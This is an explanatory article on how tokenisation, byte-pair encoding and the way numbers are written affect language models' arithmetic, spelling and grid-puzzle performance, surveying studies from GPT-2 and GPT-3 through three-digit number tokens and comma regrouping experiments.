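# Abstract problems written as text: how tokenisation and input format affect what language models can solve

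## How a problem becomes tokens, and what is lost on the way

Tokenisation cuts text into pieces, called tokens, that a language model can process. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues; ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. The model receives whatever a user types as a single sequence of tokens, whether it is a question in ordinary English, a long sum, a chess position or a puzzle made of coloured squares. Some problems lose little in the conversion, but others lose features that a person takes for granted, such as the separate digits of a number or the columns of a grid. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to work out which of the models' mistakes come from the form in which a problem arrives and which come from the models' limits in solving it.

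### Tokens, embeddings and the forward pass

A program called the tokeniser cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list, the vocabulary, in which every piece has a number. In the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, "the" with a space in front of it is 290 and "token" with a space in front of it is 6602, according to Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026). The model therefore receives those two words as 290, 6602. Spaces and capitals count as part of the text, so "red", "Red" and "red" after a space can all get different tokens, according to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*.

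These numbers are only labels, and the model makes no use of the fact that 6602 is larger than 290. It first looks up each label's embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 1,600 numbers in each embedding, according to Radford, Wu and colleagues in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. That makes a table of about 80 million numbers, and training sets all of them. Nobody writes into the table that the token "710" consists of a 7, a 1 and a 0. The embedding comes to reflect this only if the fact helps to predict text during training.

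According to the documentation of *tiktoken*, OpenAI's published tokeniser software, anyone can turn the tokens back into exactly the original text. But the list matching each label to its characters belongs to the tokeniser, and the model works without it.

After the lookup, the embeddings pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2. In each layer, every position takes in information from the positions before it. The last layer's output gives each entry in the vocabulary a probability of being the next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass. A longer input requires more computation, but each layer processes all positions in parallel, so the number of steps that can build on one another stays equal to the number of layers. A forward pass therefore has no more of these steps for a hard question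 than for an easy one.

Language models read tokens rather than plain characters mostly because tokens require less computation. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, one token covers about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word, so the same line written as characters would be about four times as long. Each layer relates positions to one another in pairs, and four times the length means sixteen times as many pairs. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, a set of tests for tokenisers, also says that training and using a model take much more computation when it reads characters or bytes (the units in which computers store text, one per letter in plain English). Performance was once a second reason, because the models that Radford and colleagues trained on raw bytes did worse than models that read words.

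Using whole words as tokens would make the line shorter still, but no list of words is complete. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, describe this problem in translation systems, whose vocabularies were typically limited to 30,000 to 50,000 words. German speakers can always form another compound, such as their word for a sewage treatment plant, that a fixed list doesn't contain. As a compromise, the tokeniser gives common words their own tokens and represents rare words as sequences of smaller pieces.

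### Byte-pair encoding on thirty-six digits

Designers usually choose the tokens with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a way to compress files and which Sennrich and colleagues adapted to language. BPE starts with single characters as its vocabulary. It then counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the designers want.

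An invented sample of fifteen numbers shows what this does. It contains 710 five times, 10 six times, 71 three times and 711 once, which makes 36 digits in all. The vocabulary starts with the ten digits and has room for three more entries. As in the original method, a pair cannot span two numbers.

| Merge | Pair counts before the merge | New token | 710 becomes | 711 becomes | Length of sample |
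|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 7, 1, 0 | 7, 1, 1 | 36 |
| First | 1+0: 11; 7+1: 9; 1+1: 1 | 10 | 7, 10 | 7, 1, 1 | 25 |
| Second | 7+10: 5; 7+1: 4; 1+1: 1 | 710 | 710 | 7, 1, 1 | 20 |
| Third | 7+1: 4; 1+1: 1 | 71 | 710 | 71, 1 | 16 |

The merges have shortened the sample from 36 tokens to 16, which is the purpose of the method. 710 is now a single token, but 711 is not. The tokeniser splits a new number by applying the merges in the order it learned them, so 7100 becomes 710|0, 7110 becomes 71|10, and 720 stays as 7|2|0.

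In the sum 710 + 1 = 711, the numbers 710 and 1 are one token each, but the answer is two tokens, 71 and 1. The zero that has to change has no token of its own. The tokeniser ignores place value, and it splits 711 between the tens and the units only because 71 was common in the sample. The tokenisers of GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated numbers in much the same way, using a vastly larger sample.

Designers can restrict BPE with a hand-written splitting rule, which divides the text into chunks before the counting begins and prevents merges across them. Radford and colleagues added one to GPT-2 because BPE was using up vocabulary entries on variants like "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". Their rule prevented merges between different kinds of character, such as letters and punctuation, with an exception for spaces. Later rules became more elaborate. According to *SuperBPE* (2025), a paper on tokens that span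 several words, GPT-3.5 introduced a limit of three digits per token.

*Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2024) uses the number 2022 to explain the case for such limits. If the whole number is one token, the model has to learn arithmetic for that token separately from every other. If the tokeniser splits it into 2|0|2|2, the model can apply what it learns about the digit 2 to other numbers.

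A splitting rule of that sort, if it separated every digit, would have blocked all three merges in the invented sample, and 710 and 711 would have become 7|1|0 and 7|1|1. A limit of three digits would have changed nothing there. Such a limit only sets the maximum token length, and which of the permitted tokens are created still depends on the sample. In Meister's comparison, for example, five tokenisers came from UnigramLM, a rival to BPE, and none of them contained a token of more than one digit, even where the splitting rule allowed longer ones.

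### A vocabulary chosen for compression

BPE judges a vocabulary by one thing, the number of tokens that the sample needs. For a tokeniser *T* and a sample of texts *b*, the quantity to make as small as possible is

*f*(*T*) = Σ length(*T*(*b*)),

where *T*(*b*) is the line of tokens for one text and the sum runs over all of them. Nothing in the formula refers to digits, spelling or the tasks that people will later give the model.

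BPE does not guarantee the shortest encoding of its training sample, because it takes the best merge available at each step and never undoes one. In *Tokenisation via Convex Relaxations*, Tempus, Whittington and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sample containing the strings abc, abd, abe, bc, bd and be, with room for three new tokens. BPE merges a and b first, which saves three symbols, and the next two merges save only one each, for a total of five. Adding the tokens bc, bd and be instead would save two symbols each, for a total of six.

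Tempus and colleagues estimated how many extra tokens this shortsightedness adds on real text. Finding the best vocabulary is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. They therefore let a token be partly in the vocabulary, say by half, which turns the search into a kind of problem that computers solve well. A real tokeniser can't use half a token, but the solution gives a minimum number of tokens that any real tokeniser would need to encode the sample. BPE used 3.3% more tokens than this minimum with a vocabulary of about 8,000 entries, 1.3% more with 32,000 and 0.4% more with 128,000.

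In June 2026 the blog Pickled ML closed the remaining gap in some settings by adding constraints that excluded solutions with partial tokens but no real tokeniser, until the best real vocabulary matched the floor. This proves the vocabulary optimal, but only for that sample and under the chosen splitting rule. The author acknowledges that the result may not be useful, because existing methods were often within 1% of optimal, a vocabulary that is optimal for its own sample may do worse on other text, and a slightly larger vocabulary makes up for slight inefficiency.

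The tokenisers in use are already very good at compression, so compressing the same chunks of text better can hardly improve reasoning. Compression has practical value, since fewer tokens make a model cheaper to run and let more text fit into its input. But *Tokenization with Split Trees* (2026) lists earlier studies that disagree on whether it also makes models better at tasks.

Dagan and colleagues found clear evidence that encoding text in fewer tokens can make a model worse at solving problems. They took a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained it further on program code with several different tokenisers. One tokeniser had no splitting rule and encoded code in about 30% fewer tokens than the tokeniser of Meta's Llama models. The model that used it solved 18.0% of the programming tasks in the HumanEval test at the first attempt, against 20.5%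 with the Llama tokeniser. The model had begun its training with the Llama tokeniser and had to adapt to the new one, but this does not seem to explain the lower score, because two other new tokenisers, both with splitting rules, scored 20.5% and 21.1% after the same switch. Vocabulary size made very little difference, with scores staying between 20.5% and 20.8% for vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 entries.

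Meister compared dozens of models of 1.27 billion parameters that differed only in their tokenisers. Better compression went with better prediction of ordinary text in the languages of the training data, but it did not significantly predict either of the two results on program code. One measure that did was how closely a tokeniser's cuts in numbers match groups of three digits counted from the end, as in 8|302|080. Models with better-aligned cuts were better at predicting code (alignment had a correlation of −0.62 with prediction error). This result is only suggestive, because Meister traces other correlations of the same measure to the difference between BPE and UnigramLM, which affects much more than how numbers are split.

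### "Can't see"

The idea that tokens hide the problem from the model circulated for years in forum threads and asides in papers. Brendan Long's *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters* (2025), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, put it in its most general form. Long lists failures that people found mysterious: language models could not count the letter r in "strawberry", used to be bad at arithmetic, and did badly on any test of visual reasoning, and Anthropic's Claude, playing a Pokémon game, could not make out which trees it was able to cut down. Long's explanation for all of these is that the model cannot see what people are asking it about. For example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, receives the word "strawberry" with its leading space as token 101830, a number that does not show the word's letters.

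Commenters objected that models have learned how words are spelled. A person who hears the word "strawberry" cannot see its letters either, but can still say how many r's it has. One commenter prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to write the word one letter per line and keep a running count, and it got three. On this view, the model has learned the spelling and can count, but by default it does not combine the two.

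Long's post originally stated that a model could answer only by memorising that token 101830 contains three r's. The corrected version concedes that the model might memorise any of several facts, including the spelling, and work out the answer from there. It cannot count the characters in its input, because the input contains no characters. Long's other example was "riedenheit", a fragment of a German word. The fragment is a single token for GPT-4o, and ChatGPT failed to reverse it. A commenter got GPT-3.5 Turbo to reverse it by dictating seven steps, but that model has a different tokeniser, so the demonstration does not show what happens when the fragment is one token.

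For images, the post's title is stronger than its text supports. Image-reading models cut a picture into small square patches and turn each patch into an embedding. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels holds 4,704 bits of colour information, and Long calculated that the 4,096 numbers Llama 3.2 Vision has for storing it are enough. He therefore dropped his planned argument that this step discards the individual pixels. He now suspects the problem lies in training, which teaches models far more about what a picture contains than about how two similar pictures differ.

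With that correction, the claim that a model "can't see" letters is sound but narrower than it first appears. The letters are missing from the input, but the model may still have learned which letters each token contains. Answering correctly then depends on retrieving those letters and using them in the computation the model has available, and "can't see" describes that part of the problem poorly.

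### Three causes that look alike from outside

A wrong answer to a problem in text can have at least three causes, and all of them can look like blindness.

BPE illustrates the loss that comes from cutting text into tokens. The text contains the digits or letters that matter, but the tokeniser groups them into tokens whose labels do not show them. Testing for this loss means keeping the problem and its layout the same and changing only where the text is cut.

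Serialisation, which happens before tokenisation, is writing a problem that has another shape, such as a grid or a network, as one line of symbols. Even if every square of a grid gets its own token, two squares that touch vertically end up a whole row apart in the line, and no tokeniser can change that. Long reports that Claude failed a puzzle from ARC-AGI, a series of tests built on coloured grids, when it received screenshots, but solved it when it received the same grid as text with one token per square. This was a single puzzle, and the change was from image to text, so it is weak evidence of how well text works in general.

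The remaining cause is limited computation. A model may receive every digit separately and in a sensible order and still fail, because the answer takes more successive steps than one forward pass provides. In a long addition, for example, a carry can run from the last column to the first. The test for this is to leave the input unchanged and let the model write intermediate steps before it answers.

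How abstract a problem is has little effect on how much is lost when it is written as text. A proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers is highly abstract, but mathematicians already write it as a sequence of words and symbols, so very little is lost when it is given to a model. A grid of coloured squares with a mirror-image pattern is awkward to write down, even though a small child can take it in at a glance.

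The causes are harder to separate in an experiment than to define, because the usual remedies act on two at once. A model runs one forward pass for every token it writes, so, as Dagan and colleagues point out, a tokeniser that shortens the text also leaves the model less computation to reason with. They cite work in which models improved when researchers added "pause" tokens that carried no information. Switching a model from three-digit to single-digit tokens changes what it receives and also triples the number of forward passes it uses to write a nine-digit answer. Similarly, telling a model to spell a word before it counts the letters turns the letters into tokens and gives the model extra passes in which to count them. If the answers improve after either change, the improvement alone does not show which cause was responsible.

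## 2019 to 2021: irregular number tokens and the first failures at arithmetic

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) had no rule for where to split a string of digits, so BPE merged whichever digit sequences were frequent.

In *bpe blues +*, the blogger nostalgebraist examined the tokens for every number from 0 to 9999, each preceded by a space as in running text. All one-digit and two-digit numbers have a single token. Of the three-digit numbers, 45% have one token and 55% have two, and nostalgebraist could find no rule that separates them. The first with two is 362, which becomes 3|62, and the next are 381 and 382. The position of the split also varies, with 485 becoming 48|5 and 495 becoming 4|95. Among four-digit numbers, 2.0% have one token, 95.7% have two and 2.4% have three. Even round numbers follow no pattern: 2500 is one token, 3500 is 35|00 and 4500 is 4|500. The figures of GPT-3's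 tokeniser in Singh and Strouse's *Tokenization counts* (2024) show the same irregularity.

### What the model has to learn about 2020 + 1

To work out 2020 + 1 = 2021, a person changes the last digit and copies the rest. If, for illustration, a tokeniser gives 2020 its own token but splits 2021 into 20|21, a model has to turn one token into two different ones. To do this by rule, it must have learned that the token for 2020 stands for 20 followed by 20, and that the answer is split into two tokens. The next sum, 2021 + 1 = 2022, follows a different pattern if 2022 becomes 20|22, because the first token stays the same and only the second changes. What the model learns from one of these sums does not obviously carry over to the other.

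Place value causes a further difficulty. The token 4 is worth 400 in 4|95 and 4,000 in 4|500. In general, if a number consists of the tokens *t*₁, *t*₂, … and *r*ᵢ is the number of digits to the right of token *t*ᵢ, then

number = Σ *t*ᵢ × 10^*r*ᵢ.

For 4761, which the tokeniser cuts into 4|76|1, this gives 4 × 10³ + 76 × 10¹ + 1 × 10⁰. The exponents depend on how many digits the later tokens contain, which the labels do not show. If every token held one digit, the model could find each exponent by counting the later tokens, but with irregular tokens it needs the length of each one and has to add the lengths. Each position also draws only on earlier ones, so at the 4 the model cannot yet determine whether it stands for four, four hundred or four thousand.

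To add numbers that are split irregularly into tokens, a model has to recover the individual digits. In 4761 + 3500, the tokens are 4|76|1 and 35|00. The hundreds digits are the 7 in 76 and the 5 in 35, so the model cannot add the numbers token by token the way a child adds them column by column.

Nostalgebraist thought irregular number tokens made arithmetic look much harder for GPT-3, but was not sure they mattered. Irregular tokens had seemed just as limiting for words, which the models were known to handle very well.

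### GPT-3's scores by number of digits

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems each. In the few-shot version, the prompt contained 50 solved problems of the same kind, followed by a new one. The examples served only as a pattern to continue, since the model received no training on the task. Only exact answers counted as correct, and the model had to give them at once, without the written working that later research introduced.

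The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, solved 100% of two-digit additions and 80.2% of three-digit ones. For subtraction, the figures were 98.9% and 94.2%. Accuracy on both operations fell to 25 to 26% with four-digit numbers and 9 to 10% with five-digit numbers.

The drop starts where the tokeniser begins to split numbers, which is consistent with irregular tokens causing it. But longer numbers also need more carrying, and any particular long number is rarer in the training text, so the addition scores alone are not enough to separate these causes.

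In the same tests, accuracy on three-digit addition was 14 percentage points lower than on three-digit subtraction, although the numbers in the questions came from the same range and so the tokeniser split them in the same ways. But about half of all sums of two numbers below 1,000 have four digits, which nearly always means at least two tokens, while a difference never has more than three digits. The gap in scores could reflect how the answers were tokenised or simply the greater length of the sums.

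GPT-3 solved only 21.3% of problems that combined three one-digit numbers, such as 9 × (7 + 5). Every number in these questions is a single token, and so are nearly all the answers, so irregular splitting of numbers can explain very little of this failure. It looks more like a shortage of computation, because the model has to work out the part in brackets and then use the result before it writes the first token of its answer.

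Model size also affected accuracy. The second-largest GPT-3, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time and other arithmetic problems less than 10% of the time. It had the same tokeniser as the largest model, so a bigger model could overcome some of the difficulty.

Brown and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers. They searched the training data for the three-digit problems, with additions written using either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The wrong answers often came from a forgotten carry, which suggested to them that the model was attempting the calculation rather than recalling a memorised answer.

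These scores are for models from 2020. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that much smaller models did simple additions almost without error. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, whose tokens can hold several digits, scored 100%, and Google's Gemma 2, which has single-digit tokens, scored 98.5%. None of these models had extra training in arithmetic.

### Embeddings and the value of a number

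A model can do arithmetic with irregular tokens only if it has learned what number each token stands for. Research on whether embeddings contain this information goes back to at least 2019, according to *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025).

Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, were surprised that a system for answering questions about a paragraph scored 89 out of 100 on questions that asked which of two quantities was larger, when it scored only 49 on its test as a whole. Nobody had taught it the size of numbers directly, so they looked for that information in the embeddings.

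Researchers took embeddings from existing models, froze them and trained a small network on top to solve a simple task. In one task, the network received five numbers of similar size and had to pick the largest, which guessing would get right about 20% of the time. It trained on 80% of the numbers in a range and was then tested on lists made from the rest. If it succeeded with numbers it had not seen in training, the embeddings must have contained information about their size.

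| Embedding | What it is built from | 0 to 99 | 0 to 999 | 0 to 9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Pieces of words and numbers | 95% | 62% | 52% |
| GloVe | Whole words and numbers | 90% | 78% | 72% |
| ELMo | Characters | 98% | 88% | 76% |
| Character network, trained on the task | Characters | 97% | 93% | 88% |
| Character network, untrained | Characters | 97% | 87% | 84% |

BERT, a Google language model, did well on numbers below 100 but fell behind all the other models on larger ones. Wallace and colleagues suspected its tokeniser, which can split two numbers close in value into very different pieces. On another task, recovering a number's value from its embedding, BERT's typical error for numbers up to 9999 was about 432, compared with 62 for ELMo, a model that reads characters.

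GloVe gives every number a single embedding and has no access to its digits, yet it beat BERT on the longer numbers. An embedding can therefore reflect a number's size even when the model can't see the digits. Splitting numbers inconsistently, as BERT does, seems to be worse than not splitting them.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of tokenisation, however, because BERT, GloVe and ELMo also differ in design and training. The character network did almost as well with random settings as after training, so part of its advantage came from its architecture. BERT was also trained on sentences, and Wallace and colleagues warned that a language model might behave strangely when given bare numbers.

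The character network's performance depended on how digits were aligned. The software normally pads short inputs with blanks on the right, which puts the first digit of 11 in the same position as the first digit of 110, although one stands for tens and the other for hundreds. When Wallace and colleagues put the blanks on the left, so that units lined up with units, the network learned faster and made substantially smaller errors.

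No representation worked reliably on numbers larger than those in training. Networks trained on numbers from 0 to 150 had to find the largest of five numbers between 151 and 160. Accuracy was 19% with GloVe, no better than guessing, 35% with BERT, and 81% with the trained character network.

### The same sum in seven forms

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, came closer to a controlled test by changing only how the numbers were written. They took a 220-million-parameter version of T5, a Google language model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on 1,000 additions such as "What is 52 plus 148?". They wrote the numbers in the questions and answers in one of seven forms, and repeated each experiment with five different sets of examples.

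| Form | How it writes 832 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decimal | 832 | Low at two digits, zero from five |
| Separate digits | 8 3 2 | Falls to zero at 15 digits |
| Underscores | 8_3_2 | Falls to zero at 15 digits |
| Fixed length | 0 8 3 2 | About 20% at 15 digits |
| English words | eight hundred thirty-two | 40 to 60% from 5 to 15 digits, fails at 20 |
| Powers of ten | 8 100 3 10 2 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |
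| Short powers of ten | 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |

When a number was written in ordinary decimal form, the tokeniser might split 132 into 1|32 but 232 into 23|2. Nogueira and colleagues thought the model would need many examples to learn that a token sometimes stands for one digit and sometimes for two. Separating the digits removed this problem and helped the model greatly with numbers of moderate length.

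Giving each digit its own token did not help enough with long numbers. The model still has to count the digits to the right of each one to work out its place value, and counting becomes harder as numbers grow. The last two forms in the table write the place value next to each digit, which raised accuracy at 15 digits from zero to nearly 100%. The experiment thus found that irregular splitting and unmarked place value are separate difficulties, and that single-digit tokens remove only the first.

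The longer forms also give the model more tokens, and so more computation for each digit of the answer. Underscores provide a rough check on this, because they also put an extra symbol between digits but don't name the place value. Accuracy with underscores still fell to zero at 15 digits, so extra tokens alone were evidently not enough.

Most of these differences disappeared with more training, although irregular tokens made addition much slower to learn. In a further experiment on numbers of up to 30 digits, Nogueira and colleagues gave the model as many as 10 million examples. Its accuracy then exceeded 99.9% with almost all the forms, but it still made errors in 2.1% of cases with ordinary decimals.

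Marking each digit's place value did not give the models a general rule for addition either. Models of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters that had trained on up to 15 digits scored zero on 20-digit additions. With training on up to 50 digits, the largest model got 98.8% of 60-digit additions right, but the 770-million-parameter model got only 44.2%. Although it could read each digit separately, one model that had trained on 30 digits skipped part of a 60-digit answer. It wrote the correct place markers at the beginning, then jumped from 10e38 to 10e27 and continued from there.

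Nogueira and colleagues also tried having the models write the answer backwards, starting with the units. This should be easier, because in the normal order a model has to work out every carry before it writes anything. When the test numbers were no longer than the training numbers, the order made little difference to addition, and most of the models handled up to 60 digits almost perfectly either way. On longer numbers, the 220-million-parameter version scored 86.2% in the normal order and zero in reverse.

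Later work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 found mixed results for the same remedy. In *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition*, Muffo and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 on arithmetic with numbers split into digits. It did remarkably well on four-digit and five-digit problems, while the same model trained on ordinary numbers did very poorly. But when GPT-3 was given the digit format only in a prompt, it did worse than Brown and colleagues had reported for ordinary numbers, which suggests that a format that is easier to learn does not necessarily help a model that was not trained on it.

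### Commas and rhymes

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who tried GPT-3 in June 2020, was among the first to argue that BPE needlessly harmed these models. Branwen's *‘LM tokenization’ directory*, a bibliography which now has well over a hundred entries, includes a 2020 note on the subject.

For arithmetic, the main evidence came from a change of format. Branwen reported that GPT-3 improved enormously when the numbers in a problem had commas in them. GPT-2's splitting rule keeps digits and punctuation in separate tokens, so the comma in 4,761 separates the thousands from the hundreds. Numbers written this way always split at the same places, though the three digits after a comma may still form one token or two. The model itself had not changed, so its poor scores on plain numbers had understated what it could do. But the comma also adds a token, marks place value in a way that Nogueira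 and colleagues later found very useful, and matches how people commonly write large numbers in English.

Branwen applied the same reasoning to verse. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could imitate a poem's style and subject, but they rarely rhymed consistently. Rhyme depends on sound, and English spelling gives a rough guide to sound. The tokens hide the spelling, so the model has to learn which words rhyme from seeing them together in poems rather than from the letters they share.

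GPT-3's bad rhymes had another possible cause. The model writes one token after another and cannot go back, so if it ends a line with "orange", it has to find a rhyme for it, whereas a human poet would rewrite the line. Seeing the letters would not help with that. A fair test would have needed a model of similar size that read characters, and nobody had one in 2020. The evidence that BPE was the cause was therefore weaker for verse than for arithmetic, where changing the format at least changed the result.

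### Familiar numbers

A rival explanation for the failures at arithmetic was the training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, asked whether models do better with numbers that appear more often in their training data. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, because OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training data. EleutherAI, a research group, had trained GPT-J on the Pile, a public collection of text in which anyone could count how often each number appeared.

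The test problems were small sums and products, such as 23 times 18. The first number was below 100 and the second between 1 and 50. For each first number, Razeghi and colleagues counted how often it occurred in the Pile and measured GPT-J's accuracy on problems that contained it. They then calculated a performance gap,

Δ = accuracy for the most frequent tenth − accuracy for the least frequent tenth.

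With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 35.9% of the multiplication problems correctly, and the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers was 77.6 percentage points. For addition, it answered 88.2% correctly, and the gap was 16.8 points. Its accuracy was more than 20 points higher when multiplying by 24 than by 23, the less common number. Even the "rare" numbers in the test appeared millions of times in the Pile.

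Irregular splitting of the questions cannot explain these gaps, because GPT-J has the same tokeniser as GPT-2, which gives every number below 100 its own token. Some of the products are long enough to be split, so tokenisation may have affected multiplication. But the sums never exceed 150, and all numbers that small have one token, so nothing was split in the addition test. GPT-J still did better there on the more common numbers.

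To check GPT-3 for memorisation, Brown and colleagues searched its training data for whole problems and found hardly any. Razeghi and colleagues showed that models tend to be more accurate when a single number in the problem occurs more often in the training data. A model may therefore owe its answer partly to familiarity with the numbers, even if it has never read the problem before.

They did not claim that frequency causes the difference, and it may not. Common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier for anyone to multiply. The test had only about 100 first numbers, so each tenth contained about ten, and a few easy cases could have a large effect. The gap also disappeared when GPT-J converted decades into years with eight examples, a task on which it reached 99.6%. That task only requires putting a zero on the end, which the model had apparently learned to do for common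 and uncommon numbers alike.

The two explanations make different predictions. If irregular tokens are the problem, a model should do worse on irregularly split numbers than on other numbers of the same length and frequency, and it should improve when only the splits change. If frequency is the problem, a model should do worse on rarer numbers even when they are split the same way as common ones, and adding more of the rare numbers to the training text should help.

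Neither token splitting nor familiarity easily explains all of these results. GPT-J's gap in addition appeared even though the numbers were not split. Hardly anyone writes 832 as 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0, so a model that relied on familiarity should have done worst with that form, but T5 learned it best. Nogueira and colleagues also trained T5 to add numbers in base 19, which it can hardly have seen in ordinary text. It reached 97.6% after 1,000 examples, while a model with no previous training on text scored zero, so T5 had gained more from that training than a set of memorised sums.

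The two explanations are compatible, and *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on these models, lists both. Familiarity could apparently make up for awkward tokens. For example, GPT-3 could add 12345678 and 87654321, a sum that may well appear often in text, although it failed on most ordinary sums half as long.

Frequency and tokenisation are also connected through BPE, which is more likely to give a common number its own token. Rare numbers are therefore harder for the model both because it has seen them less often and because the tokeniser is more likely to split them. Dagan and colleagues argued that a model has to learn arithmetic separately for each whole-number token. If so, these tokens may make frequency matter more. On this view, tokenisation caused part of the gap that Razeghi and colleagues measured.

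Finding out would require training the same model twice on the same text, once with GPT-2's tokens and once with separate digits, and comparing the gaps. Razeghi and colleagues studied only models that were already trained, and recommended experiments that intervene in training as the next step.

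## 2022 to 2024: fixed-length digit tokens and what they changed

From 2022, developers increasingly wrote a rule for digits instead of leaving number tokens to BPE. Google gave every digit its own token in PaLM, and a year later Meta did the same in Llama 1 and 2, as did Mistral in its first model. OpenAI's tokeniser for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits and splits longer numbers into groups of three, starting from the left. Under either rule, all numbers of the same length split in the same places, which was not the case in GPT-3.

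Singh and Strouse listed the number tokens of well-known models up to early 2024, and Buckley (2024) added several models released later that year in *Right to Left Integer Tokenization*. The entries for Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2 come from *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026).

| Year | Plain BPE | Single-digit tokens | Three-digit tokens |
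|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2021 | GPT-3, Gopher, GPT-J | | |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | PaLM | GPT-3.5 |
| 2023 | Claude 2.1 | Llama 1 and 2, Mistral | GPT-4 |
| 2024 | OLMo | Gemma 2, Qwen 2 | Llama 3, GPT-4o, Claude 3 |

Gopher and Chinchilla are DeepMind models, and OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI. Meta switched from single-digit tokens to groups of three digits with Llama 3. All the three-digit models in the table except Claude 3 group digits from the left.

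Anthropic has not published Claude 3's tokeniser, so Buckley inferred the grouping from the model's behaviour. He asked Claude to copy the number 1000. When he limited the reply to two tokens, Claude wrote "1", and when he allowed three, it wrote "1000". This suggests the split 1|000, and the extra token seems to be an invisible one that precedes numbers. A left-to-right tokeniser would have produced "100" first.

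Developers still have not settled on one way to tokenise numbers. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists single-digit tokens for the Qwen models and three-digit tokens for OpenAI's latest open models.

### Long numbers or a large addition table

Single-digit tokens split a long number into up to three times as many tokens as three-digit tokens do, but they leave the model much less to learn. To add two digits in a column, it needs the sums of 10 × 10 = 100 pairs, or 200 cases if a carry can come in from the right. With three-digit tokens, there are 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million pairs, or 2 million cases allowing for a carry. In general, tokens of *k* digits shorten an *n*-digit number to about *n*/*k* tokens but enlarge the addition table to 10^(2*k*) pairs.

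A model does not have to memorise the whole table, because the sums follow a pattern. *Modular Arithmetic* found that models with three-digit tokens, such as Llama 3, have separate internal pathways for the hundreds, tens and units of a token, so they have evidently learned which digits their tokens contain.

This learning can fail when tokens get longer. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared two tokenisers on the addition of six-digit numbers. With three-digit tokens, the model's embeddings came to show a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10 (the last of which is the number's final digit). With a single token for most six-digit numbers, the embeddings showed none of these remainders.

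Singh and Strouse guessed that OpenAI chose three-digit tokens for compression, since the same amount of training then covers more numbers. They also thought these tokens might help with long sums, because a carry has to pass between tokens only at every third digit.

In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual case for a large vocabulary does not apply to numbers. Some strings of letters are far more common than others, and most combinations are not words. But joining any two strings of digits gives a valid number, and number tokens vary much less in frequency. Predicting the next number token also often requires a calculation, which is harder than choosing a likely word.

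*Goat* (Liu and Low, 2023) provided early support for giving each digit its own token. Liu and Low trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama further on about a million computer-generated arithmetic problems. It then added and subtracted numbers of up to 16 digits almost without error, and without writing intermediate steps. Other open models given the same training, including Bloom, OPT and Pythia, could not match it. Liu and Low credited Llama's single-digit tokens, but the models also differed in their original training, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap was due to the tokens.

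Llama received every digit separately but still could not learn to multiply two long numbers directly. Even with two-digit numbers, it needed nearly ten passes through the training data to reach about 90% accuracy. When it learned to write out the steps first, one pass was enough for a similar result. The digits were separate in both cases, so the difficulty looks like a shortage of computation.

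### Commas that regroup the digits

Singh and Strouse tested whether it matters which end of a number the groups of three start from. OpenAI's software accepts text, not tokens, so they could not set the groups directly. They used commas instead, as Branwen had done with GPT-3. Writing 8302080 as 8,302,080 changes the grouping from 830|208|0 to 8|302|080.

Their test had 90 addition problems, ten for each combination of lengths from seven to nine digits, so every number in the questions took three tokens. Each prompt contained eight solved examples in the same format. GPT-3.5 solved 75.6% of the problems without commas and 97.8% with them. GPT-4 solved 84.4% without commas and 98.9% with them, a drop from 14 errors to one.

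Singh and Strouse tested whether the comma helped for reasons other than the grouping, such as its familiarity, by replacing it with a space, a full stop, a dollar sign or a hash sign, as in 8#302#080. The choice of separator made little difference. Hardly anyone writes numbers with hash signs, so familiarity cannot explain much of the gain.

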